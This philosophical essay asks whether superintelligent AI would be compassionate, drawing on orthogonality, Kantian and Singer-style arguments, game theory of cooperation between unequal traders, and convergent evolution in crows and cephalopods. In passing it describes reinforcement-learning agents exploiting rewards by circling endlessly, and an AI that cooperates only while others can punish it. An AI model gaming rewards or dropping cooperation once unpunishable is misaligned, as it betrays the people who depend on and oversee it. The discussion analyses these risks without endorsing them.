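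Internalists hold that anyone who grasps that an act is cruel and wrong already feels some reluctance to do it. A program that feels none has only recorded that the act is classed as wrong. Dung accepts this for the sake of argument and asks what it would mean for an AI. Internalists usually allow that a professor of moral philosophy could write excellent papers and give good advice but have no inclination to behave well. They deny only that such a person sincerely judges anything to be wrong. Perhaps the professor uses "wrong" to mean what other people call wrong. Likewise, if a superintelligence said that killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, the internalist would conclude that it had not made a genuine moral judgement, but that conclusion would not protect anyone.

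The argument depends on what it takes to "know" a moral fact. If answering moral questions correctly is enough, a superior mind would probably know the moral facts, but it might not care about them. If knowing them requires being moved by them, a superior mind that knew them would care, but we no longer have the argument's reason for thinking that intelligence is enough to know them.

Many internalists claim only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and an AI might be neither. They also allow that other motives can override a moral one, as when a smoker sincerely thinks he ought to quit for his children's sake but lights another cigarette.

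Even an AI that always did what morality required might not be good for us, depending on what the moral facts are. Dung notes that a morally adequate superintelligence might cause human extinction if extinction were morally good, though he adds that in that case we probably ought not to resist. Anyone who uses moral realism to predict a compassionate AI is also assuming that the moral facts favour compassion.

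The American philosopher Peter Railton has a different reason for expecting understanding and motivation to develop together. On Dung's account, Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what matters ethically may depend on each other. If so, nobody could easily remove the ethical ability from a highly intelligent system without damaging its other abilities. Railton bases this partly on the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. Dung replies that the ability to reason about morality is not a motive to be moral. This may not answer Railton, because "responding" to somebody's distress seems to involve more than describing it correctly. Railton does not claim that every superintelligence must be moral, so his suggestion would support only the weak version of value convergence, that intelligent minds usually come to care about others.

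Dung thinks that to settle the matter, critics of the orthogonality thesis would have to show that an agent needs certain final goals to learn to solve certain problems. Experience with *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, suggests otherwise. Engineers can train such a system to be excellent at collecting almost any reward they specify. Some programs trained on video games became very good at moving in circles forever, because this scored more than playing the game as intended. But games are a narrow test, and Dung leaves open whether a wide range of rewards could produce the ability to handle complicated tasks in the real world. He also doubts whether his reasoning extends to systems that learn in other ways, because it is less clear what their final goals would be.

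### Learning what to want

The American philosopher Steve Petersen thinks that moral motivation might arise from the way an AI acquires its goal. In *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016), he starts from the fact that even "maximise paperclips" is too vague for anyone to program. The goal doesn't specify whether staples count, or paperclips 20 nanometres long, or ones so flimsy that they snap at the first use. It also doesn't specify whether paperclips still count when there is no paper left to clip because the machine has turned it all into paperclips. Nobody could settle all such questions in advance, so a superintelligence with a goal of any complexity would have to learn what its goal was.

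But learning requires a standard of correctness, and this creates a dilemma. If the machine revises its paperclip goal to meet some deeper standard, then that standard was its real goal all along, much as Häggström argued. If there is no deeper standard, the revision is arbitrary and the machine has learned nothing. Petersen proposes coherence as the standard. An agent can adjust its goals and beliefs until they fit together, treating none as beyond question, and coherence is too formal to count as a goal itself. He thinks people do this routinely. When Ebenezer Scrooge comes to prefer good cheer to money, we can say that he has acquired a new final goal or that he has learned what his old goal, happiness, consists in, and there is no sharp line between these descriptions.

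Petersen next uses an example from Sharon Street to argue that a coherent agent must be able to count on cooperation from its future selves. Street describes a woman called Hortense who, like Parfit's man, does not care about pain on future Tuesdays. When Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday, she knows that she will be horrified when the day comes and will cancel, so she may have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. For software, though, "future self" is not well defined, because a program can be copied, split or merged. There may be no fact about whether the program that finishes a task is the one that planned it. What matters is that both belong to the same chain of purposes, which Petersen calls a "teleological thread".

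Petersen then argues that the thread also runs back to the machine's human designers, so the machine should consider what they wanted when working out its own goal. It would realise that they wanted paperclips to hold paper together, and would make useful ones. If the designer was a mad scientist taking revenge on an office-supply store, the machine would see that she too had predecessors, and that no sharp line divided her goals from other people's. It would end up looking for a goal that fitted with everybody's, which Petersen thinks is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

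The argument is weakest where it extends from the machine's copies to other people. A machine has reason to cooperate with its copies because they share its goal. People who want to stay alive and not become paperclips do not share that goal, so by the same test they would fall outside the thread. Petersen could answer that a machine still learning its goal does not yet know who shares it. That may be true, but something has to determine how much weight the machine gives to each person's wishes while it is learning, and coherence alone does not determine this. Understanding people's wishes would not necessarily make the machine share them, just as a historian can understand exactly why a dictator wanted a war without wanting one.

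Petersen lists five claims that he thinks Bostrom would accept and adds his own claim about predecessors. He gives about a 30 per cent chance that superintelligences will automatically be "superethical", roughly the result of combining six independent claims that each have a probability of a little over 80 per cent. He admits that the argument would give no protection if somebody could specify a paperclip exactly, down to its alloy and dimensions, because the machine would not have to learn its goal.

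### Consistency and the coherent sadist

Immanuel Kant thought reason could govern what people want as well as how they get it. The Australian philosopher David Chalmers considered what this would mean for AI in "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010). He discusses an *intelligence explosion*, in which machines design more intelligent machines, which design still more intelligent ones. If rationality increased along with intelligence, and fully rational beings were fully moral, there would be a morality explosion too. Chalmers is more sympathetic to Hume's view than to Kant's, but says he cannot be certain. He also points out that a Kantian machine would be harder to control, since it might find the values its makers gave it irrational and reject them.

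Kant judged an action by whether the person could want everyone to act on the same principle. Suppose a man who needs money considers borrowing it with a false promise to repay. If everybody in difficulty did this, nobody would believe such promises and the trick would not work, so he cannot want everyone to do it. The test does not rule out all selfishness, though. An egoist could want everyone to pursue their own interests, and might even enjoy the competition.

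The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard, in *The Sources of Normativity* (1992), therefore gives a longer argument. People can step back from a desire and ask whether it is a good reason to act. To answer, they rely on some idea of who they are, such as a parent, a doctor or a citizen. They need some such idea in order to act at all, and they need it because they are human, which for Korsgaard means that they can reflect and choose their own ends. Her conclusion, in a passage that Philosophy News reproduces, is that "you must value your own humanity if you are to act at all". From there the argument for concern about others can be put like this:

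1. An agent that acts for reasons must value its own capacity to choose.
2. If that capacity is valuable in one agent, it is valuable in every agent that has it.
3. A rational agent acts consistently with what it values.
4. So a rational agent respects the capacity to choose in everyone.

The argument depends mainly on the step from one agent to every agent, and an egoist can refuse to take it. Two chess players each have a reason to win, and each knows that the other's reason is just as good, but neither is inconsistent in refusing to help the other. Similarly, an egoist can accept that each agent's capacity to choose matters to that agent. He would be inconsistent if he claimed that his own capacity mattered from everybody's point of view while nobody else's did, but he doesn't have to claim that.

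Korsgaard replies that reasons cannot be private in this way, just as the meanings of words cannot be. If somebody calls your name in the street, you hear a person who wants you to stop, not just a noise, and you will feel that you should stop unless you have a reason to keep walking. On this view, a torturer who understands "please stop" has already recognised a reason to stop. But understanding a plea requires only cognitive empathy. A kidnapper may understand the same words perfectly well and treat them as useful evidence that the ransom will soon arrive. Korsgaard reports in *Valuing Our Humanity* that readers have doubted several points in the argument.

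A sadist can be more consistent than the egoist. Petersen cites an objection by the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who imagined a coherent version of the Roman emperor Caligula who aims to maximise suffering in the world. This Caligula need not make an exception for himself, and should favour his own torture if it would increase total suffering.

The Kantian can answer that Caligula's aim has authority over him only because he chose it. He must therefore value the ability to choose, which his victims also have. Caligula might reply that he chose suffering because he thinks it is worth having. If he gives no further reason, the Kantian may say that he is driven by a craving and is not fully an agent. But then the argument doesn't apply to him, because it applies only to full agents. The Israeli philosopher David Enoch raised this kind of objection in "Agency, Shmagency" (2006). If being an agent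 commits us to certain values, someone could ask why he should not be a "shmagent", who does much the same things without the commitments.

A 2015 post on Oxford University Press's blog points out that even if Kant was right about rational agents with conscious goals, plans and values, a machine could lack these and still be extremely efficient at changing the world to satisfy its desires. Chalmers similarly argues that the kind of rationality Kant had in mind may already include morality, in which case there is no reason to expect such rationality to increase with intelligence.

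If the argument succeeds, it shows that intelligent agents would respect others, which is not quite the same as having compassion for them. Kant describes a man so weighed down by his own troubles that he no longer feels any sympathy, but who still helps people in distress because it is his duty. A machine like this man would be much better to live with than one like Caligula. It would be compassionate if it wanted the suffering to end for the other person's sake, but not if it wanted only to comply with a principle.

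### Singer's expanding circle

In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), the philosopher Peter Singer argues that evolution first gave humans concern for their relatives and for those who return favours, and that reasoning then extended this concern to others. Someone who wants the largest share of a group's meat cannot justify it by saying "because it's for me". He has to give a reason that the others could accept, which means treating his own interests as one set among many. Once people reason this way within the tribe, they will find it hard to say why the interests of the next tribe, or eventually those of animals, should count for less. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator because it may take people further than they meant to go.

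This is a plausible account of some moral change among people. As a prediction about any intelligent mind, it assumes an initial concern to extend and a need to justify oneself to equals, and a machine may lack either. An agent that can take the meat without asking does not have to give reasons, and one that can deceive the others may give reasons it doesn't believe. An agent can also resolve an inconsistency in more than one way. A father who realises that his own children are no more important than other people's might start to care about the others, or he might decide that by "important" he only ever meant "important to me".

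Singer and the Polish philosopher Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek later used universal concern to answer Street's argument from evolution. They argue that natural selection would not favour giving equal weight to the good of complete strangers, so perhaps we accept that principle because reason lets us see that it is true. Street could again reply that people have only extended an evolved concern. Even if Singer and de Lazari-Radek are right, their argument supports only the claim that there are moral facts, and the crate-counting program could know any number of moral facts without caring about them.

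### Care as the driver of intelligence

The arguments so far are attempts to derive concern for others from intelligence. In *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (2022), Thomas Doctor, Michael Levin and colleagues mostly reason in the other direction and propose that care drives intelligence. They define *stress* as the gap between a system's current state and the best state for it. *Care* is concern for relieving stress, and *intelligence* is the capacity to identify and seek that relief. By these definitions, a bacterium cares about the sugar around it.

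One argument compares agents by the size of their "cognitive light cone", which Levin, in *Why We Fear Diverse Intelligence Like AI*, defines as the scale in space and time of the largest goal an agent could pursue. A bacterium's goals extend a tiny distance and a short time ahead. A dog's goals extend further, though it probably cannot care about what will happen 100 miles away in two months. People can have goals that extend beyond their own deaths. On this account, an agent that comes to care about more things becomes more intelligent, because it has more to measure, predict and change.

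Doctor and colleagues think that moving from sensing one's own stress to sensing somebody else's is a small step, because the sensors that monitor an agent's own condition only have to face outwards as well. Their example is cells in the body that are joined to their neighbours by channels through which molecules pass directly. When an injury causes a surge of calcium in one cell, the surge spreads to the next, which cannot distinguish it from a surge caused by its own injury. A cell that harmed its neighbour would therefore suffer the effects within seconds. They say that such cells are still as selfish as before, but serve a larger self.

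Their highest example of care is the bodhisattva, a Buddhist figure who vows to attain complete knowledge for the benefit of all sentient beings. The vow's goal has no limit in space or time, so by their measure it opens the way to unlimited intelligence. They also draw on the Buddhist teaching that the enduring self is an illusion, which is meant to remove the reason for putting one's own needs first. This argument somewhat resembles Petersen's about software without clear boundaries, and it has a similar difficulty. Someone who stopped believing in selves might conclude either that everyone's suffering matters equally or that nobody's matters very much.

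By their own definition, this care need not be compassion, since a bacterium can care about sugar without wishing anybody well. Their conclusion refers to "compassion (in the sense of practical concern)", where practical concern means being willing and able to spend energy on monitoring and controlling something. An anaesthetist and an interrogator may both watch a person's pulse closely and act on every change, one to prevent pain and the other to prolong it. Both show practical concern in this sense, but only the anaesthetist might be showing compassion.

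Doctor and colleagues consider an unkind agent that vows to subjugate everyone in time and space for its own pleasure. They argue that its goal is smaller than it seems, because one individual's wishes are limited and predictable, while the bodhisattva has to discover the needs of countless different beings. Māra, a demon in Buddhist tradition, is a harder case, because he wants nothing for himself and seeks to prevent every being from awakening. Doctor and colleagues reply that he only wants to keep things as they are, which takes less measurement and change than transforming them. This reply seems doubtful. A lock-maker who wants a safe to stay shut has to anticipate every new method thieves might invent. If beings kept finding new paths to awakening, Māra would have to find those paths too, and understand each being about as well as the bodhisattva does.

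The proposal is partly right. An agent that wants nothing has no reason to learn, and a doctor who cares about her patients may study harder than one who doesn't. But ambition, fear and a desire to make paperclips can also be reasons to learn. If "care" covers all of these, then every intelligent agent cares, and we can't use the word to predict how an agent will treat others.

### Cooperation among intelligent devils

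Perhaps an intelligent agent does not have to care about others in order to treat them decently. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant wrote that even a nation of devils could solve the problem of setting up a state, provided that they were intelligent. Each devil wants laws to protect him and would secretly like to exempt himself. With a well-designed constitution, the devils' selfish aims hold one another in check, and they behave in public as if they had no such wishes. The argument is:

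1. An intelligent agent pursues its goals by the most effective means it can find.
2. Cooperating with others is more effective than exploiting or fighting them.
3. So an intelligent agent cooperates.

This conclusion depends entirely on whether cooperation is more effective, which varies with the circumstances. It doesn't require moral facts or concern for anyone.

Game theorists study the question with the *prisoner's dilemma*. Suppose two traders exchange sealed crates. Each can cooperate by filling the crate as agreed, or cheat by sending it empty. If both cheat, the exchange breaks down into conflict. The table gives one trader's payoffs, and the other's are the same with the roles swapped.

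| | The other cooperates | The other cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **This trader cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **This trader cheats** | 5 | 1 |

If two traders meet only once, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Cheating gets a trader 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other cheats. Two clever and selfish traders will therefore get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

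Now suppose that they expect to meet again and again. Let *d* be the weight a trader puts on the future, so that a payoff in the next round is worth *d* times the same payoff now. The weight may be below 1 because the trader is impatient, or because there is some chance that each meeting will be the last. Suppose also that each trader cooperates until the other cheats, and after that never cooperates again. The two courses are then worth:

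cooperating = 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3 / (1 − *d*)

cheating = 5 + *d* + *d*² + … = 5 + *d* / (1 − *d*)

Multiplying both by (1 − *d*) shows that cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*, which means that *d* must be at least 0.5. In general, the lowest weight that makes cooperation stable is

(payoff from cheating − payoff from cooperating) / (payoff from cheating − payoff from conflict)

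and here that is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5. A trader who cheats gains 2 at once and loses 2 in every later round, so the temptation fails if later rounds matter enough. If *d* is the chance of another meeting, a weight of 0.5 corresponds to two meetings on average, counting the present one.

Neither trader has to like the other for this to work. Greater intelligence may help, because a more intelligent trader can see further ahead and is harder to cheat unnoticed. But the calculation shows only that cooperation can last once both traders expect it. Mutual cheating is also stable, since neither trader gains by being the first to fill a crate. Cooperation also fails if both know which meeting will be the last. They will cheat at that meeting, so they have no future cooperation to lose by cheating at the one before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier meeting.

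### When one side is much stronger

The traders were equals, and each did badly from conflict. A stronger party may do well from conflict, because it can take what it wants or make the goods itself. Suppose the stronger trader's payoff from conflict rises while all other payoffs stay the same.

| Stronger trader's payoff from conflict | Weight on the future needed for it to cooperate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
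| 2 | 0.67 |
| 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 2.9 | 0.95 |
| 3 | No weight below 1 is enough |

At 2.5, the stronger trader loses only 0.5 in each later round by cheating, so it must expect about five meetings, rather than two, for cooperation to be worthwhile. At 3, it gains 2 by cheating and loses nothing in later rounds, so the weaker trader's threat to stop cooperating no longer deters it, however patient it is. More intelligence would not lead the stronger trader to cooperate, because it is not cheating by mistake.

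The weaker trader could offer better terms. If it gives up 1 of its 3 units in every round, the stronger trader gets 4 from cooperating and 3 from conflict, and its threshold falls back to (5 − 4) / (5 − 3) = 0.5. The weaker trader now gets 2, compared with 1 from conflict. Both gain from cooperating, but the weaker trader is in effect handing over tribute. As the stronger trader's payoff from conflict rises, the weaker one has to give up more, until it has nothing left to offer.

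The economic principle of comparative advantage is a reason to think that the weak will always have something to offer. Even if one party is better at producing everything, both can gain when each specialises in what it gives up least to produce. But this shows only that trade can be better than no trade, not that it is better than taking the other party's land or electricity and using them more productively. Horses could still pull carts after engines became cheaper, but their owners stopped keeping most of them because feed and stables cost more than the work was worth.

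Other strong parties might penalise conflict. If the penalty were 2 per round, the stronger trader's payoff from conflict would drop from 3 to 1, and a weight of 0.5 would again be enough. This is how Kant's constitution restrains a devil who is stronger than his neighbour. It works if the others can jointly overpower him and have a reason to do so, such as the fear that they might be next. An agent that was unsure of its own strength might also cooperate, for fear of a stronger one it had not noticed.

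*Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats cooperation as the default for superintelligent AI and the paperclip maximiser as a pathological exception. It usefully lists some evidence that would count against this, such as experiments in which AI systems defect more often as they become more intelligent. But experiments between equally powerful agents could miss the problem, because an AI might cooperate with anyone who could punish it and stop when they no longer could, even if its intelligence stayed the same.

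Concern for the other party can make cooperation worthwhile when self-interest alone cannot. Suppose the stronger trader gets 3 from conflict, as in the last row of the table, but values each unit the weaker trader gets at a quarter of one of its own. Cooperation is then worth 3.75 to it in each round, conflict 3.25 and successful cheating 5. It will cooperate if its weight on the future is at least (5 − 3.75) / (5 − 3.25), or about 0.71. If it valued the other's units at two-thirds of its own, it would fill the crate even if the two would never meet again.

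If the stronger party has no such concern, a much weaker one can expect good treatment only while it is useful, dangerous or protected by someone else. Such treatment is still valuable, and people rely on it every day when they deal with strangers. But it doesn't help those who can neither return a kindness nor punish a wrong, such as a newborn with no relatives. Every human might be in that position relative to a sufficiently powerful AI.

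## Intelligence that evolved separately in birds and octopuses

If intelligence brings concern for others with it, then animals that became intelligent separately should have become caring as well. Biologists call the separate evolution of similar traits in unrelated lineages *convergent evolution*, and the standard example is the eye. Octopuses and humans both have camera-like eyes, with a lens that focuses an image on a retina, but their last common ancestor did not. When two lineages evolve the same design independently, the task it performs probably helps explain the design, whereas a trait found in only one lineage may be an accident of that lineage's history.

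Biologists can run the evolution of bacteria several times from the same starting point. In 1988 the American biologist Richard Lenski put the same strain of *E. coli* into twelve flasks and left the populations to evolve. All twelve came to grow faster and have larger cells, but only one began to feed on the citrate that had been in every flask from the start, and this took about 31,500 generations. Nobody can rerun the evolution of a large brain, so convergent evolution is the closest we have to a repeated experiment.

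The comparison is badly controlled, though. Two lineages may be alike because both inherited a trait, or the parts for building it, from the same ancestor. They may also have lived in similar conditions, which could have produced both intelligence and kindness without either causing the other. *Self‐control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates* (Miller, Boeckle and colleagues, 2019) describes these three groups as having comparable mental abilities and similar social and ecological circumstances. If crows and apes both turned out to be caring, we could not tell whether the cause was their intelligence or their social life. A clever animal that lives alone would be more informative, and octopuses come close to that.

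### Crows that choose a tool in advance

New Caledonian crows use sticks and leaves as tools in the wild. In *Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows* (2009), Wimpenny, Weir and colleagues gave seven captive birds six tasks in which the food was out of reach. In the hardest, a crow had to use one tool to fetch a second, the second to fetch a third, and the third to get the food. Five of the seven used tools in sequence, four of them on their first trial, and four repeatedly solved the three-tool task. The experimenters found no firm evidence that the crows planned the sequence as a person might. The crows may simply have treated any tool they couldn't reach as something worth fetching.

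Planning is easier to test if an animal has to choose now for a later task. In 2017 Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath of Lund University reported that ravens could do this. The birds learned to open a box with a tool. Later, with the box gone, they could take one object from a tray holding the tool and several useless things. The researchers returned the box 15 minutes later. The ravens chose and used the right tool in roughly four out of five trials.

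But a raven might pick the tool without thinking about the box. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* mentions an alternative interpretation of the raven results, and *What can associative learning do for planning?* develops one with computer simulations. In this account, the tool had regularly come just before food during training, so it had acquired a value of its own, while the useless objects had not. People can likewise pick up a coin in the street without planning to buy anything. A simulated learner that chose by these values behaved much as the ravens did.

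*New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment that partly answers this objection. A crow saw an apparatus with food in it, chose among five objects five minutes later, and got access to the apparatus ten minutes after that. Each of the two kinds of apparatus needed a different tool. The crows chose the tool that fitted the apparatus they had seen, and passed over tools that had been useful before. A general liking for tools would not produce this pattern, although a learned link between each apparatus and its tool might. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* (Barton and Barrett, 2025) notes that researchers still disagree about whether such choices show that a crow can represent its future needs. On either view, the crow learns, predicts and chooses effective means, and the dispute is about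 how widely it could apply the skill.

### Whether birds and mammals built their brains separately

A bird with a 10-gram brain can do much of what a chimpanzee with a 400-gram brain can do, according to the neuroscientist Onur Güntürkün in Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025). Mammals do much of their reasoning with the neocortex, an outer sheet with six layers of neurons. Birds instead have clusters of neurons without obvious layers, and a century ago anatomists concluded that bird behaviour was mostly reflex.

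In the 1960s Harvey Karten traced the connections in pigeon brains and found that a region called the dorsal ventricular ridge contained circuits much like those of the mammalian neocortex. He concluded that birds and mammals had inherited these circuits from a common ancestor, a lizard-like animal that lived about 320 million years ago. Luis Puelles later compared embryos and concluded that the circuits had evolved separately, because the ridge and the neocortex grow from different parts of the embryonic brain.

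Three studies published in *Science* in February 2025 combined these approaches. One of them, *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, by Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, compared chicks, mice and geckos. In all three animals, one set of neurons receives information from the senses, a second combines it with other information, and a third sends the result to other parts of the brain. To see which set forms first, the researchers injected chick embryos at different stages with a substance that marks new neurons. The receiving neurons were among the first to form in the chick's ridge, whereas in the mouse other neurons of the cortex form before them. The ridge also develops from a part of the embryo that in mammals mostly produces the amygdala and an area involved in smell. If birds and mammals had inherited the complete circuit from a common ancestor,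 we would expect it to develop in much the same way in both, so Rueda-Alaña and colleagues conclude that it evolved separately.

Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, found that birds share with mammals and reptiles most types of inhibitory neuron, which quieten other neurons. Most of the excitatory types had diverged, except in the hippocampus, a region important for memory. *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* adds that the stretches of DNA that control genes in the inhibitory neurons are also very similar in birds and mammals. Birds and mammals therefore seem to have evolved similar circuits independently, partly from inherited components. Maria Tosches of Columbia University told Quanta Magazine that Puelles was right, but Güntürkün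 thought the results were closer to Karten's view.

These findings concern sensory circuits in chickens, mice and geckos, so they are only indirect evidence about how crows and apes became intelligent. They also leave open whether birds and mammals evolved their capacity for attachment separately, which is the question that matters most for compassion. An animal can evolve new circuits for reasoning while keeping much older ones for mating and parenting. Birds and mammals both inherited hormones of the oxytocin family from a common ancestor, and these hormones influence pair bonds and parental behaviour in many species. If ravens and chimpanzees both form close attachments, the reason may be this shared inheritance rather than their intelligence.

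### Short lives and few companions

The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans lived more than 500 million years ago. Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish are cephalopods, a group of molluscs, and their intelligence shares much less ancestry with ours than a crow's does. Most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms, and an arm keeps exploring for a while after it is severed.

In *Cuttlefish exert self-control in a delay of gratification task* (2021), Alexandra Schnell and colleagues tested how long six cuttlefish would wait for better food. Each animal faced two transparent chambers. One opened at once and contained raw prawn. The other contained live shrimp, which cuttlefish prefer, but opened only after a delay, and a cuttlefish that took the prawn lost the shrimp. The longest delays they tolerated ranged from 50 to 130 seconds, comparable to those tolerated by some large-brained vertebrates.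 They took the prawn when the shrimp was impossible to get, so they were not just slow to eat. Those that waited longest were also better at learning which of two markers led to food, and at relearning when the experimenters switched them. *Waiting for a better possibility* describes a similar link in children and chimpanzees between patience and performance on other tests.

Cuttlefish can also keep track of past meals. In the training for *Episodic-like memory is preserved with age in cuttlefish*, an ordinary food became available again in one place after an hour, and a preferred food became available in another after three hours. To do well, a cuttlefish had to remember what it had eaten, where, and how long ago. Old cuttlefish could still do this.

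The usual explanation for intelligence in apes, dolphins and crows is that a large brain uses a lot of energy but makes up for it over a long life and in complicated dealings with companions. This explanation is hard to apply to most cephalopods, which live for only a year or two, breed once and die, and have fairly simple social lives. *Grow Smart and Die Young* (Piero Amodio and colleagues, 2019) proposes a different one, based on the loss of the external shell in the ancestors of octopuses and cuttlefish. Losing the shell exposed these animals to predators, so they had little to gain from growing slowly and preparing for a long life. It also let them move into new habitats, where they had to find hidden food, hide without a shell and deal with many kinds of predator. Intelligence helped with all of this, even without a complex social life.

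Some comparative evidence supports them. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* states its main finding in its title, and Barton and Barrett also note that cephalopods with larger brains are not more social or longer-lived. The nautilus, a relative that kept its shell, lives for about twenty years and has a simpler brain, as Amodio and colleagues would expect. Still, the ancestors of octopuses lost their shells hundreds of millions of years ago, and *Giant genome of the vampire squid* says only that this loss "may" have driven the evolution of sophisticated nervous systems.

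An octopus mother usually stops eating, guards her eggs and keeps fresh water moving over them until she dies. Bruce Robison and colleagues watched a deep-sea octopus off California guard one clutch for 53 months, longer than any other animal is known to have guarded its eggs. But once the eggs hatch, the young are on their own, with no parent to feed them, teach them or tolerate their mistakes.

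The octopus is therefore good evidence that animals can become flexible learners without forming attachments, but weaker evidence that they can do so without compassion. Perhaps an octopus that spent more time near others would be disturbed when one was injured. Solitary animals have few chances to show concern, and biologists have rarely been able to look for it.

### Hunting with fish

Octopuses are usually solitary, but they sometimes hunt with fish. *Multidimensional social influence drives leadership and composition-dependent success in octopus–fish hunting groups* (2024) describes 13 hunts by day octopuses and several kinds of fish, which Sampaio, Sridhar and colleagues filmed during about 120 hours of diving, mostly in the Red Sea. They reconstructed the animals' movements in three dimensions to see who followed whom. Goatfish did most of the exploring and led the group towards new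 places, but the octopus decided whether the group went. If it stayed put, the fish usually turned back, because they needed its arms to drive prey out of crevices.

The octopus benefited too, at least from some partners. An octopus catches hidden prey by spreading its web over a rock or coral. On its own, it did this about 7.6 times in 100 seconds, for 4.6 seconds each time. With blue goatfish and no blacktip groupers around, it did this only 2.4 times, but for 13.8 seconds each time. The divers could not count the prey, so they estimated success from how long each attempt lasted. They had shown in a separate experiment that octopuses covered baited objects for longer than empty ones. Blacktip groupers, which mostly wait for others to find food, brought the octopus little or no benefit and were the fish it punched most.

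This complicates the view that octopuses have no social life. An octopus can adjust to several partners at once, learn from what they do, and discourage those that contribute little. Sampaio and colleagues see signs of social competence in this, which they think is very unusual in an animal that has little to do with its own species. But the goatfish are useful to the octopus, and nothing in the hunts suggests that it cares what happens to them. It behaves prosocially in the sense used here, since the fish get meals they could not reach by themselves, but its dealings with them are more like repeated trade between selfish partners than friendship.

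### What recurs and what varies

Intelligent birds differ from octopuses mostly in how they live with others. Ravens are far more social than octopuses. They keep long-term partners, and *What constitutes “social complexity” and “social intelligence” in birds?* compares their knowledge of one another's relationships with that of monkeys and hyenas. Young New Caledonian crows often stay for a year or more with their parents, who let them handle tools while they learn to make their own.

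| | Ravens and New Caledonian crows | Octopuses and cuttlefish |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and flexible learning | Yes | Yes |
| Planning | Good evidence, though the mechanism is in dispute | Some hints, such as octopuses that carry shells for later shelter |
| Attachment | Lasting pairs | None known |
| Parental care | Both parents feed the young | Octopus mothers guard eggs; no care after hatching |
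| Tolerance of their own kind | Often considerable, especially among relatives and partners | Usually low, and many species eat one another |

Memory, flexible learning and perhaps planning appear in both birds and octopuses, but the traits closest to compassion do not. Tolerance and attachment also fall short of compassion, and experiments on helping are needed to determine whether a crow or parrot helps another in need.

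Barton and Barrett would be cautious about the upper half of the table. They argue that researchers look for abilities that people value in themselves, such as planning and self-control, and then assume that an animal that passes a test has the same ability in a different body. Nobody asks whether humans are "wingless crows". Two animals can solve the same problem by different processes, and their bodies may contribute to the solution. If they are right, we have shown that intelligent behaviour evolved more than once, but we know less about whether similar minds did. That would also weaken the case for value convergence, since the lineages would have even less in common.

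### Would aliens think as we do?

In *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky (1985) argues that some ways of thinking should recur even on other planets. His first reason is that every problem-solver has limited time, space and materials. To use them well, it has to represent objects, causes and goals, remember what worked, and break a hard problem into easier ones. A creature that took in each scene as an undivided whole would never see the same thing twice, so it could not learn from experience.

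His second reason, which he calls *sparseness*, is that some ideas have no simple rivals. Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow once worked through the first few thousand of the simplest possible computer programs. Most stopped, erased their data or got stuck in a loop. The few that did anything interesting all added one symbol to a row, again and again. This is a form of counting, so Minsky expected any mind that searches among simple processes to come across arithmetic early. It could not easily come across a slightly different arithmetic. Suppose we leave out the number 4 and say that 2 and 2 make 5. Then 5 has to be even, as do 7 and 9, and once the system is consistent again, we have only renamed the old numbers.

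Minsky calls his own arguments "very weak". He concedes that beings far more advanced than us who no longer worry about survival might have concerns we couldn't understand, and that sparseness must fail at some point because complicated things can vary in many ways. He also assumes that the aliens are motivated to cooperate, but his argument doesn't guarantee this. He lists self-awareness among the things intelligence needs, so that a problem-solver can look after its own welfare. Neither his list nor Levin's list of what all agents share includes the welfare of others.

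Concern for others doesn't seem to be an idea without simple rivals, as arithmetic is. Changing one sum would break the rest of arithmetic, but in the flooded port we could lower the value of a person from three crates to two, or to none, and the program planned just as well. An animal can care about its eggs, its mate, its group or nobody, and clever animals differ in how far their concern extends. Fair exchange is a more likely candidate. Minsky thought that we and the aliens might share enough ideas to trade, and anyone who meets the same partners repeatedly may learn that keeping a bargain is useful. We might therefore understand such aliens and trade with them without being able to count on their mercy.

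### Gould, Conway Morris and the single case

Biologists also disagree about whether anything like human intelligence would evolve a second time. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the American palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould discussed the Burgess Shale, a Canadian fossil deposit of strange sea animals from about 500 million years ago. Only some of their lineages survived, and Gould thought nobody at the time could have predicted which. He argued that if the history of life were replayed from that point, different lineages would survive, and the chance of anything like human intelligence evolving would be tiny.

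Simon Conway Morris, a British palaeontologist whose work on those fossils Gould had praised, drew nearly the opposite lesson. In *Life's Solution* (2003) he collected hundreds of cases of convergence, from eyes to social systems, and argued that there are few good solutions to the problems of living. If evolution ran again, he argued, it might take a different route but would keep arriving at the same solutions. He thought something like us was close to inevitable on a planet like Earth, although he suspected such planets were very rare.

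Part of the disagreement is about how closely two results must match to count as the same. Birds and mammals both have circuits that receive, combine and pass on information, as Conway Morris would expect, but they make them from partly different cells in a different order, as Gould would expect. Examples of convergence, however, give little support to Conway Morris's view of human-level intelligence. Powered flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats. Australia, which had no land link to other continents for tens of millions of years, produced its own gliding mammals and mole-like burrowers, but no counterpart to human beings. As far as anyone knows, human-level intelligence has evolved only once. Its evolution on Earth tells us little about the odds, because no one could ask the question on a planet where it hadn't evolved.

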